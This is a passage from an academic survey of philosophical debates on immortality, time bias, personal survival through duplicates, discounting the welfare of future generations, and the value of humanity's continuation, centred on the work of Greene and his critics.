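Greene's use of near bias is surprising, since he co-wrote *Against Time Bias*. In his 2021 commentary on the philosopher Craig Callender, Greene says that near bias is irrational because a near-biased person prefers, for an arbitrary reason, a life that is worse by her own standards. In a footnote, he says he might allow "a very slight near bias" to avoid Koopmans's paradox, but only in an eternal life, and he regards this as part of the neutralist position.

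The exception has some justification. The neutral immortal never gets the treat, while the immortal who discounts at 2 per cent gets 100 units of pleasure. Near bias makes her life better, so part of Greene's complaint doesn't apply, though the complaint about arbitrariness still does. In the commentary Greene borrows an example of someone who prefers a fish and chip shop because it is more likely to give her food poisoning. He says that even if she adds that the shop is also cheaper, the food poisoning still isn't a good reason to prefer it. Similarly, an immortal needs to stop waiting at some point, but that doesn't make a pleasure's nearness a good reason to prefer it.

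She could also avoid the paradox without near bias by deciding to take the treat in year 500 and sticking to her decision. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on *Time Biases*, Sullivan's later case for neutrality relies partly on the principle that a rational person prefers her life to go as well as possible from now on. In the treat case no choice is best, because whichever year she picks, the next would be better. A neutral immortal therefore has to settle for a year that is good enough. This takes some resolve, but she doesn't have to care less about her future.

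I think the best way to reconcile the papers is to read the 2021 footnote literally. It allows only enough near bias to prevent endless postponement, and perhaps even that much is unnecessary.

It does not allow a person to ignore everything beyond a thousand years, which is a huge departure from neutrality. Yet Greene used that departure in 2017 as his main illustration of how near bias could replace death. The illustration would be easier to defend if near bias were rational. Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides of that question, but Greene can't easily rely on near bias being rational.

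### Whether she would want the endless part

Near bias also makes it harder to explain why anyone would want an endless life. Suppose a woman gives no weight to anything more than a thousand years away, and someone offers her a choice between an elixir that gives her exactly a thousand more years and one that gives her endless life. Both lives are the same for the thousand years she cares about, so she has no reason now to prefer the endless one for the sake of its later years.

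She may have an indirect reason, because if she takes the thousand-year elixir, she might spend her last century dreading death, and that dread falls within the period she cares about. She also knows that next year she will care about year 1001. Like Belshaw's Max, who always expects to want another 30 years, she will never reach a point where she is glad to stop. But the fact that she will keep having reasons to go on doesn't give her a reason today to want the whole of an endless life.

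Gradual discounting has a similar effect. At 2 per cent a year, an endless life of equally good years is worth only as much to her today as 51 undiscounted years, and only about 60 per cent more than a life with 50 years left. At 0.1 per cent it is worth about 1,000 undiscounted years, which gives her much more reason to want it but much less reason to do anything soon. Greene could say that the endless life is good for her whether or not she now cares about its later years. This is plausible and fits his view that we should count all times equally, but it makes the life's value depend on years that she has to discount to feel any scarcity.

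### Other sources of scarcity

Greene doesn't rely on near bias alone. If someone objects that near bias is irrational, he replies that scarcity has many possible sources, and they can't all be irrational. One source is the basic alternative itself. If you know you will enter the pleasure machine at 85, and you think what you do outside it matters more, your time outside is scarce even though you will never die, so you have a reason to finish your novel before you enter.

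This supports Greene's claim that something other than death can make time scarce. But the machine works as a deadline only because you must enter it and because the time inside counts for less. Scheffler could say that the machine plays the same role as death, and that his argument needs only a limit on the time that matters. The example also offers little support for the philosophy professor's hope of thousands of years of teaching and friendship in the ordinary world.

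Another source is concern for people who will die. An immortal doctor has to treat a child's pneumonia this week, because the child's time is limited. Her work matters if the child's life does, and Scheffler agrees that finite lives have value. Greene thinks she could go on like this indefinitely, since conditions for mortals might keep improving and deteriorating. If no mortals were left to help, she could retire to her experience machine. The example depends on other people's deaths, though not on her own, so it doesn't answer Nussbaum's earlier worry about a world in which nobody dies.

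Oskam and Buben look for limits that would exist even in such a world. They draw on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who distinguished measured time, which is divided into separate intervals, from lived time, which flows continuously. They argue that Scheffler relies too much on measured time when he describes life as a series of stages with an end. Nobody experiences her own life as complete, because nobody experiences being dead. They conclude that lived time would be scarce even for someone who could not die, because it never stops or reverses.

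That conclusion is too quick, because although an immortal can't have last Tuesday back, she has endless Tuesdays ahead of her. Oskam and Buben's examples are more convincing. Nobody can become the world's greatest hot-dog eater once hot-dog-eating contests have ended, and a person who loses someone's affection may never regain it. Such opportunities disappear however long someone lives, so even a neutral immortal would sometimes have to choose. Oskam and Buben add that she would have more at stake than we do, because she might regret a missed chance forever. This wouldn't be true of Greene's professor, who would eventually forget it.

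Forgetting also affects two of Smuts's other worries. He thinks that immortals would have no reason to compete to be first, since people would eventually forget who had been first and someone else could enjoy the same experience. Pereira and Timmerman reply that a person may want to be first, not just to feel as if she were. Smuts also thinks that immortals could not be proud of their achievements, because anyone would succeed given enough time. But if skills fade along with memories, a person cannot accumulate practice for ever, and writing a great symphony might be as hard in her ten-thousandth year as in her fiftieth.

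### The place of one commitment in a very long life

Even a person who faces real choices might find that each one matters less. Beglin (2017), in *Should I Choose to Never Die?*, illustrates this with the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with an AI operating system and is crushed to learn that she is in love with 641 other people. She may love him no less, but their relationship is a much smaller part of her life than of his. Beglin suggests that an immortal who had 641 relationships one after another would face a similar problem. A 50-year marriage takes up most of an 80-year life, but only half a per cent of a 10,000-year life.

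Beglin worries that if we were immortal, our lives would no longer stand for anything. We admire grandparents who have dedicated their lives to each other, partly because they gave up other lives they could have had. Near bias doesn't restore this sacrifice, because an immortal who is eager to marry soon may still marry hundreds of times.

Beglin admits that a commitment can matter to a person now without being central to her life as a whole. An immortal might also dedicate herself forever to something inexhaustible, such as justice. But he doubts that this would satisfy most people, who care more about particular friends and relatives than about being a good friend in general. He concludes only that we should hesitate before choosing endless life, not that it would be worthless, and he limits his argument to people who could never die.

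Greene's professor might not notice the loss, because she remembers only her recent relationships and each could seem as important to her as ours do to us. This fits his claim that we could replace death "without a perceived loss of value". But someone deciding today whether to live for ten thousand years can see what she would be giving up. If she wants her marriage to be what her life was about, she has a reason to refuse, even if she would later forget the marriage. The extra years might still be worth more to her.

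## Endings, future generations and the survival of humanity

Greene's pleasure-machine argument assumes that an ordinary life ending in death can have value. In *‘It Doesn’t Matter Because One Day it Will End’*, Greene (2021) argues against people who think that nothing they do matters because it will all eventually be over and forgotten. If they were right, a life of eighty years and a life of ten thousand would be equally pointless.

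### Things that end

Greene compares time with space to show that a longer life would not relieve this worry unless it was endless. Someone who feels insignificant because she is small would presumably feel better if she grew large enough to affect the whole universe. But if she is troubled that her life will end, a much longer life that also ends would not help.

Greene reviews three existing arguments for the inference and finds the objections to them persuasive. He discusses the "permanence principle", roughly that only what lasts forever matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Singer replies by imagining an aid project that frees a poor village from debt and hunger. In a thousand years the villagers and their grandchildren will all be dead, but Singer answers that this doesn't make the effort a waste. Robert Nozick asked why the lack of an infinite future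 should disturb us more than the lack of an infinite past. If only permanent things mattered, having a beginning should seem as bad as having an end.

Another idea is that life is like a story, whose ending affects what the earlier parts mean. Psychologists have found that the end of an experience has an outsized effect on how people judge it. Greene replies that this finding concerns how people look back on an experience, whereas the person in despair is looking forward. People also look for a purpose in helping others who will outlive them. Greene thinks this could help someone who only wants her influence to last a bit longer. But David Benatar finds it circular to say that you exist to help your neighbour and your neighbour exists to help you, because we can still ask why either of you exists.

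Greene suspects that the inference gets much of its psychological power from our attitudes to time. His example is Ecclesiastes, which says that the wise man dies just like the fool and that people will forget them both. Once everyone has forgotten them, it no longer seems to matter which of them was wise, so it seems not to matter now either. The philosopher F. H. Bradley made a similar argument about pleasure.

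1. Once a pleasure is over, it no longer matters.
2. If it will not matter then, it does not matter now.
3. Every pleasure will one day be over.
4. So no pleasure matters now.

Greene argues that premises 1 and 2 depend on incompatible views of time, so the conclusion doesn't follow on either view. On a future-biased view, a holiday matters only until it is over, so premise 1 is true but premise 2 is false. On a temporally neutral view, the holiday matters as much the year after as the year before, so premise 1 is false.

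Greene's other time-bias argument seems to concern the traces that things leave behind. A book may still matter after its author dies because people read it, but one day there will be no trace of it. There was also no sign of it long before she wrote it, and nobody finds that depressing. A neutral person should treat the two absences alike, so if the earlier one doesn't make writing the book pointless, neither does the later one. A future-biased person can treat them differently, but she has no reason to think that the book doesn't matter while people are still reading it.

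A pessimist could avoid the inconsistency by insisting that a thing matters only if it matters at every time. But this claim is close to the permanence principle, and the pessimist would have to defend it against Singer. The future-biased view also offers limited comfort, since it implies that a dying woman's past pleasures no longer matter. Greene is neutral about time, so he can say that they still do. Some philosophers who accept future bias apply it only to pleasures and pains, so they could at least say that her achievements still matter.

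### Surviving as a duplicate

In his forthcoming paper "We Will All Live Forever", Greene questions whether bodily death is an ending. He says in the abstract on PhilPeople that people with a secular and scientific worldview mostly take for granted that they die when their bodies stop functioning. He thinks recent developments in cosmology and in theories of personal identity should make them reconsider. The relevant theories are psychological ones, which allow a person to survive without their body.

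Loew gives one such argument in *Boltzmannian Immortality*. Entropy is, very roughly, a measure of disorder. It nearly always increases, which is why gas released into a box spreads out, but there is a tiny chance that it will decrease. If the universe lasts forever, it will probably settle into a state of maximum entropy, and even the most improbable fluctuations will then have endless time to occur. Loew concludes that one of them will almost surely produce an exact duplicate of you as you were shortly before you died, with your brain and life functions intact. He admits that we cannot be certain that the universe meets all the conditions for this.

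Loew uses a case from Derek Parfit to argue that you would survive as this duplicate. A scanner on Earth destroys your body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars uses the recording to build an exact copy out of new matter. Many people think you would wake up on Mars. On the most permissive psychological theory, you would survive even if the copy matched you by coincidence, so a chance duplicate would be enough. But most psychological theories also require your mental states to cause the duplicate's.

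Loew argues that a chance duplicate can meet this requirement too. He assumes that the laws of physics are deterministic and that mental differences always involve physical differences. If you had not seen a white light just before you died, the universe would have been slightly different at every later time. The conditions that are about to produce a duplicate are so delicate that almost any difference would prevent the duplicate from forming. So without your experience of the light, the duplicate would probably never have existed. On a widely accepted account of causation, this makes your experience a cause of the duplicate's memory.

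By the same reasoning, the position of the cup on your desk is a cause of everything the duplicate thinks. Loew doesn't consider this an objection, because events have far more causes than we ordinarily notice. But this kind of dependence is strange. If you had seen a green light before Parfit's scanner recorded you, the person on Mars would remember it. That particular duplicate, however, would not exist if you had seen a green light before you died. Someone who thinks you survive on Mars because the scanner transmitted the contents of your mind therefore has a reason to deny that you survive as the duplicate. This casts doubt on Loew's larger claim that if surviving death is possible, we almost surely will.

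Other people reject both kinds of survival. An article in Scientific American compares a copy of you to a twin, and points out that no twin looks at the other and thinks "There I am". Twins don't share memories, so the comparison isn't exact. But Loew expects many duplicates of you, and they can't all be you without being the same person as each other. A defender could adopt David Lewis's view that people can overlap, or say that survival doesn't require strict identity.

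Duplicates might also exist already. Greene (2018) mentions in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* that many cosmologists think the universe is probably infinite and contains many beings just like us. The physicist Max Tegmark estimates that your nearest duplicate is about 10^(10^28) metres away. Tegmark and the physicist Brian Greene say that somewhere your duplicates live out every possible variation of your life.

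In *Evil Twins and the Multiverse*, Satta accepts that physics may support duplicates whose lives match yours from start to finish, since your own life proves that such a life is possible. He denies that physics alone supports duplicates whose lives differ from yours. No known law of quantum mechanics clearly forbids a zoo tiger from picking the lock of its cage, buying a hammer and building a houseboat, but what we know about tigers suggests that this never happens anywhere. Similarly, someone whose history has been exactly like yours might always make the same choice as you.

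This distinction matters for survival because a duplicate whose whole life matches yours will die when you do. You would need one who matches you until your death and then keeps living, which is one of the variations Satta questions. Loew's duplicates are less vulnerable to this objection, since they form in new surroundings where their later lives could easily differ from yours.

However, their later lives might be very short. Loew reports cosmologists' worry that fluctuations will produce far more isolated brains than ordinary observers. If so, most of your successors might last only moments, unlike Greene's philosophy professor. The worry also threatens the argument itself, because if you are probably an isolated brain, you can't trust your memories of having learned any cosmology.

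### Discounting the welfare of future people

Most people care about what happens after their deaths, even if they expect no afterlife. Governments also have to compare costs today with benefits to people who are not yet alive. One reason to give future money less weight is that money invested now will buy more later. A *pure* time preference instead gives the same amount of welfare less weight merely because it comes later. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit 500 years away counts for about 0.7 per cent of the same benefit now.

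Economists and philosophers disagree about whether to use such a rate. Descriptivists think the rate should reflect people's actual preferences. Prescriptivists think it should rest on moral argument, and they often conclude that it should be zero. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that both sides are focusing on the wrong thing. He thinks that when people care less about future generations, it is because of social distance rather than distance in time.

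Greene's evidence is partly psychological. People show near bias mainly about their own pleasures and pains, and experiments have found that time biases weaken or disappear when people consider someone else's experiences. Near bias also seems to depend on having to wait. Suppose you can have one cookie now or two in ten hours, but you will spend those hours unconscious in a stasis chamber and they will seem to last a few seconds. Greene expects the single cookie to lose much of its appeal. Since the dead don't experience waiting, he sees little reason to think near bias explains our attitudes to what happens after we die.

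Greene also borrows a case from Tyler Cowen and Parfit, in which you must die of cancer at twenty-one because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. A time-biased Cleopatra would care more about a victim in 1522 than one in 2022. Greene finds this implausible because both victims are strangers to her. He thinks she might be more willing to give up her dessert for a future queen than for a commoner.

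Psychologists have begun to measure this kind of bias. They ask people to imagine ranking the hundred people closest to them, then to choose between, say, $25 for themselves and $100 for the person at a particular rank. Greene hopes economists will eventually use the results to replace time discounting with social discounting. In the meantime, he suggests they could relabel their rate of pure time preference as an estimate of social preference.

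The Cleopatra example is better evidence that people have the preferences Greene describes than that those preferences are justified. Favouring queens is less arbitrary than favouring an earlier century, but hardly admirable. Greene claims only that social bias is a better reason for discounting than time bias. He advises prescriptivists who want future welfare to count equally to argue against social bias directly, as philosophers already do when they discuss charity towards distant strangers. Mogensen is more sympathetic to discounting, and in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* he defends giving extra weight to people nearer to us in time on the basis of partiality between generations.

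### Postponement without end

Giving all generations equal weight is a problem if the future is endless, because finite resources divided equally among infinitely many generations would leave each with nothing. Koopmans's paradox arose in models of whole economies with this problem. Greene allows a very slight near bias in an individual's eternal life, so one might expect him to make the same exception for humanity.

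In the 2024 paper, Greene says that someone who calls pure time preference arbitrary in finite cases but accepts it in infinite ones is in a "curious position". His own position on eternal lives looks much like this. For humanity, he instead recommends a very slight social time preference, which he thinks is easier to justify.

A social preference probably would not solve Koopmans's problem, although this is an inference from Greene's examples and not a claim he makes. Cleopatra feels about as distant from people in 1522 as from people in 2022. If we are like her, people living 1,000 years from now matter to us about as much as people living 500 years from now. A planner who can produce a larger benefit by waiting the extra 500 years will therefore wait, and the same reasoning will apply again after that. Even if concern keeps falling with social distance, experiments suggest that it falls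 ever more slowly, so a benefit that grows by a fixed percentage each year, like the immortal's treat, will eventually outweigh the discount.

An individual can also avoid waiting forever by choosing a date and sticking to it, but one generation can't easily make the next one keep to its date. The best reason for a planner not to wait forever may be that humanity might not last.

### If humanity ended

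Scheffler thinks humanity's survival matters to us much more than we realize. In the thought experiment behind this view, which Altshuler explains in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, you will live out your natural lifespan, but the Earth and everyone on it will be destroyed thirty days after your death. Some projects, such as a long search for a cure for cancer, would immediately become pointless. Scheffler conjectures that many others, including art and scholarship, would lose much of their value to us because they presuppose an audience or continue a tradition.

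A cancer researcher in the doomsday scenario despairs because her project will fail when there is nobody to cure, not because cures eventually stop mattering. Her reasoning therefore differs from the inference that Greene criticized in 2021. Scheffler's conjecture is less certain for projects that depend less directly on future people. Harry Frankfurt objects that an artist could find great satisfaction in a painting nobody will be around to admire. Altshuler replies by imagining Frankfurt alone on an island that will sink soon after he dies, and suspects that most of us would stop writing philosophy there, even if we still thought it was valuable.

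Greene's 2024 paper includes a related case, in which philosophers learn that soon after they die, people will stop doing philosophy for many years and then take it up again, starting with the work written before the gap. Greene thinks that the philosophers' work would still matter to them. If so, they need somebody to continue the tradition eventually, but it makes little difference when.

Scheffler also concludes that in some respects the survival of strangers matters more to us than our own, because we carry on with our projects knowing that we will die, but would abandon many of them if we knew that humanity was about to end. Altshuler thinks this comparison is unfair because we have always known that we are mortal, and we choose projects that suit mortals, often ones that later people can continue. A fair comparison would require Scheffler to imagine immortals who suddenly discover that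 they will die. Their projects might collapse as well. If Altshuler is right, people who lived for ten thousand years might depend less on later generations, because they could finish more of their projects themselves.

In his 2018 paper, Greene warns that humanity might end if our world is a computer simulation and whoever runs it shuts it down. He says we might cause them to do this by simulating our ancestors or by running experiments to test whether we are in a simulation.

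Jonathan Knutzen has suggested that extinction would be bad partly because it would leave humanity's collective projects unfinished, especially science. He thinks these projects can make human history meaningful, much as a person's projects can make her life meaningful. But his view implies that once humanity had completed science, it would be in a position rather like Elina Makropulos's, with nothing left to do that would give it a reason to go on.

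Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, replies that if collective meaning resembles individual meaning, it can also come from projects that have no natural end, such as creating art and making sure that people have decent lives. This resembles the suggestion that an immortal could devote herself to justice forever. Masny adds that even if humanity had never started a worthwhile project, it would have a reason to survive so that it could start one. His argument is conditional, though, and he doesn't try to show that collective meaning is a distinct kind of value.

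Masny also disputes Knutzen's view that meaning gives us a special reason to want a long history. Suppose billions of people complete science in five decades, or the same number complete it over five thousand years with equal effort and cooperation. Masny thinks the two histories are about equally meaningful, other things being equal.

### Fewer people living longer

Greene leaves open whether very long lives would be good all things considered. If the world can hold only a limited number of people, longer lives mean fewer births. A constant population of 8 billion could have about 100 million births a year if everyone lived to 80, but only 800,000 if everyone lived to 10,000.

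In *Longevity*, MacLean (2024) considers a much smaller change. Worlds A and B have the same constant population, and everyone is healthy. People live for 80 years in A and for 100 in B, so over five centuries about a quarter more people are born in A. MacLean thinks A is probably better. People in B are more likely to know their great-grandchildren, and B has more older people with experience, but A has more young people and can admit more immigrants. He compares this with the case for mandatory retirement in universities, which makes room for people with new ideas.

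His argument also depends on the claim that extra years usually add nothing to the value of a life that is already full. If Aunt Tillie and Uncle Joe both had full and happy lives, he thinks Tillie's life was no better for lasting six years longer. He allows exceptions for late achievements, such as the flower paintings that Manet made while he was dying. He doesn't think the extra years would be boring, and he rejects Williams's argument that they would be.

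Even if MacLean is right about Tillie, his point may not apply to Greene's professor. MacLean compares extra years to a third week of holiday in Spain, which achieves nothing that the first two weeks hadn't. But he says a stay of three months or a year would be a different kind of trip, with different goals. Living for thousands of years, with several careers, might similarly be a different kind of life. MacLean also accepts that our idea of a full life changes as people live longer, although he sees no reason to spend money on changing it.

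Longer lives could also weaken the concern for future generations that Scheffler describes. MacLean observes that if everyone now alive lived forever and no new people were born, nobody could leave anything to posterity. People value cathedrals, great art and the environment partly as a legacy, and he thinks losing this would be a worse consequence of immortality than boredom.

John Broome, on the other hand, thinks that we normally consider it better to continue a life than to replace it. We think it better to save a baby than to let her die, even if her parents would then have another. MacLean agrees about the baby, but his reasons are her unrealized potential and her parents' love for her in particular, and he thinks that such reasons weaken with age. Broome isn't sure that it would be better to give a hundred-year-old another hundred years than to have a new person live for a hundred.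 For Greene's professor, the alternative to one life of ten thousand years would be 125 lives of eighty years each.
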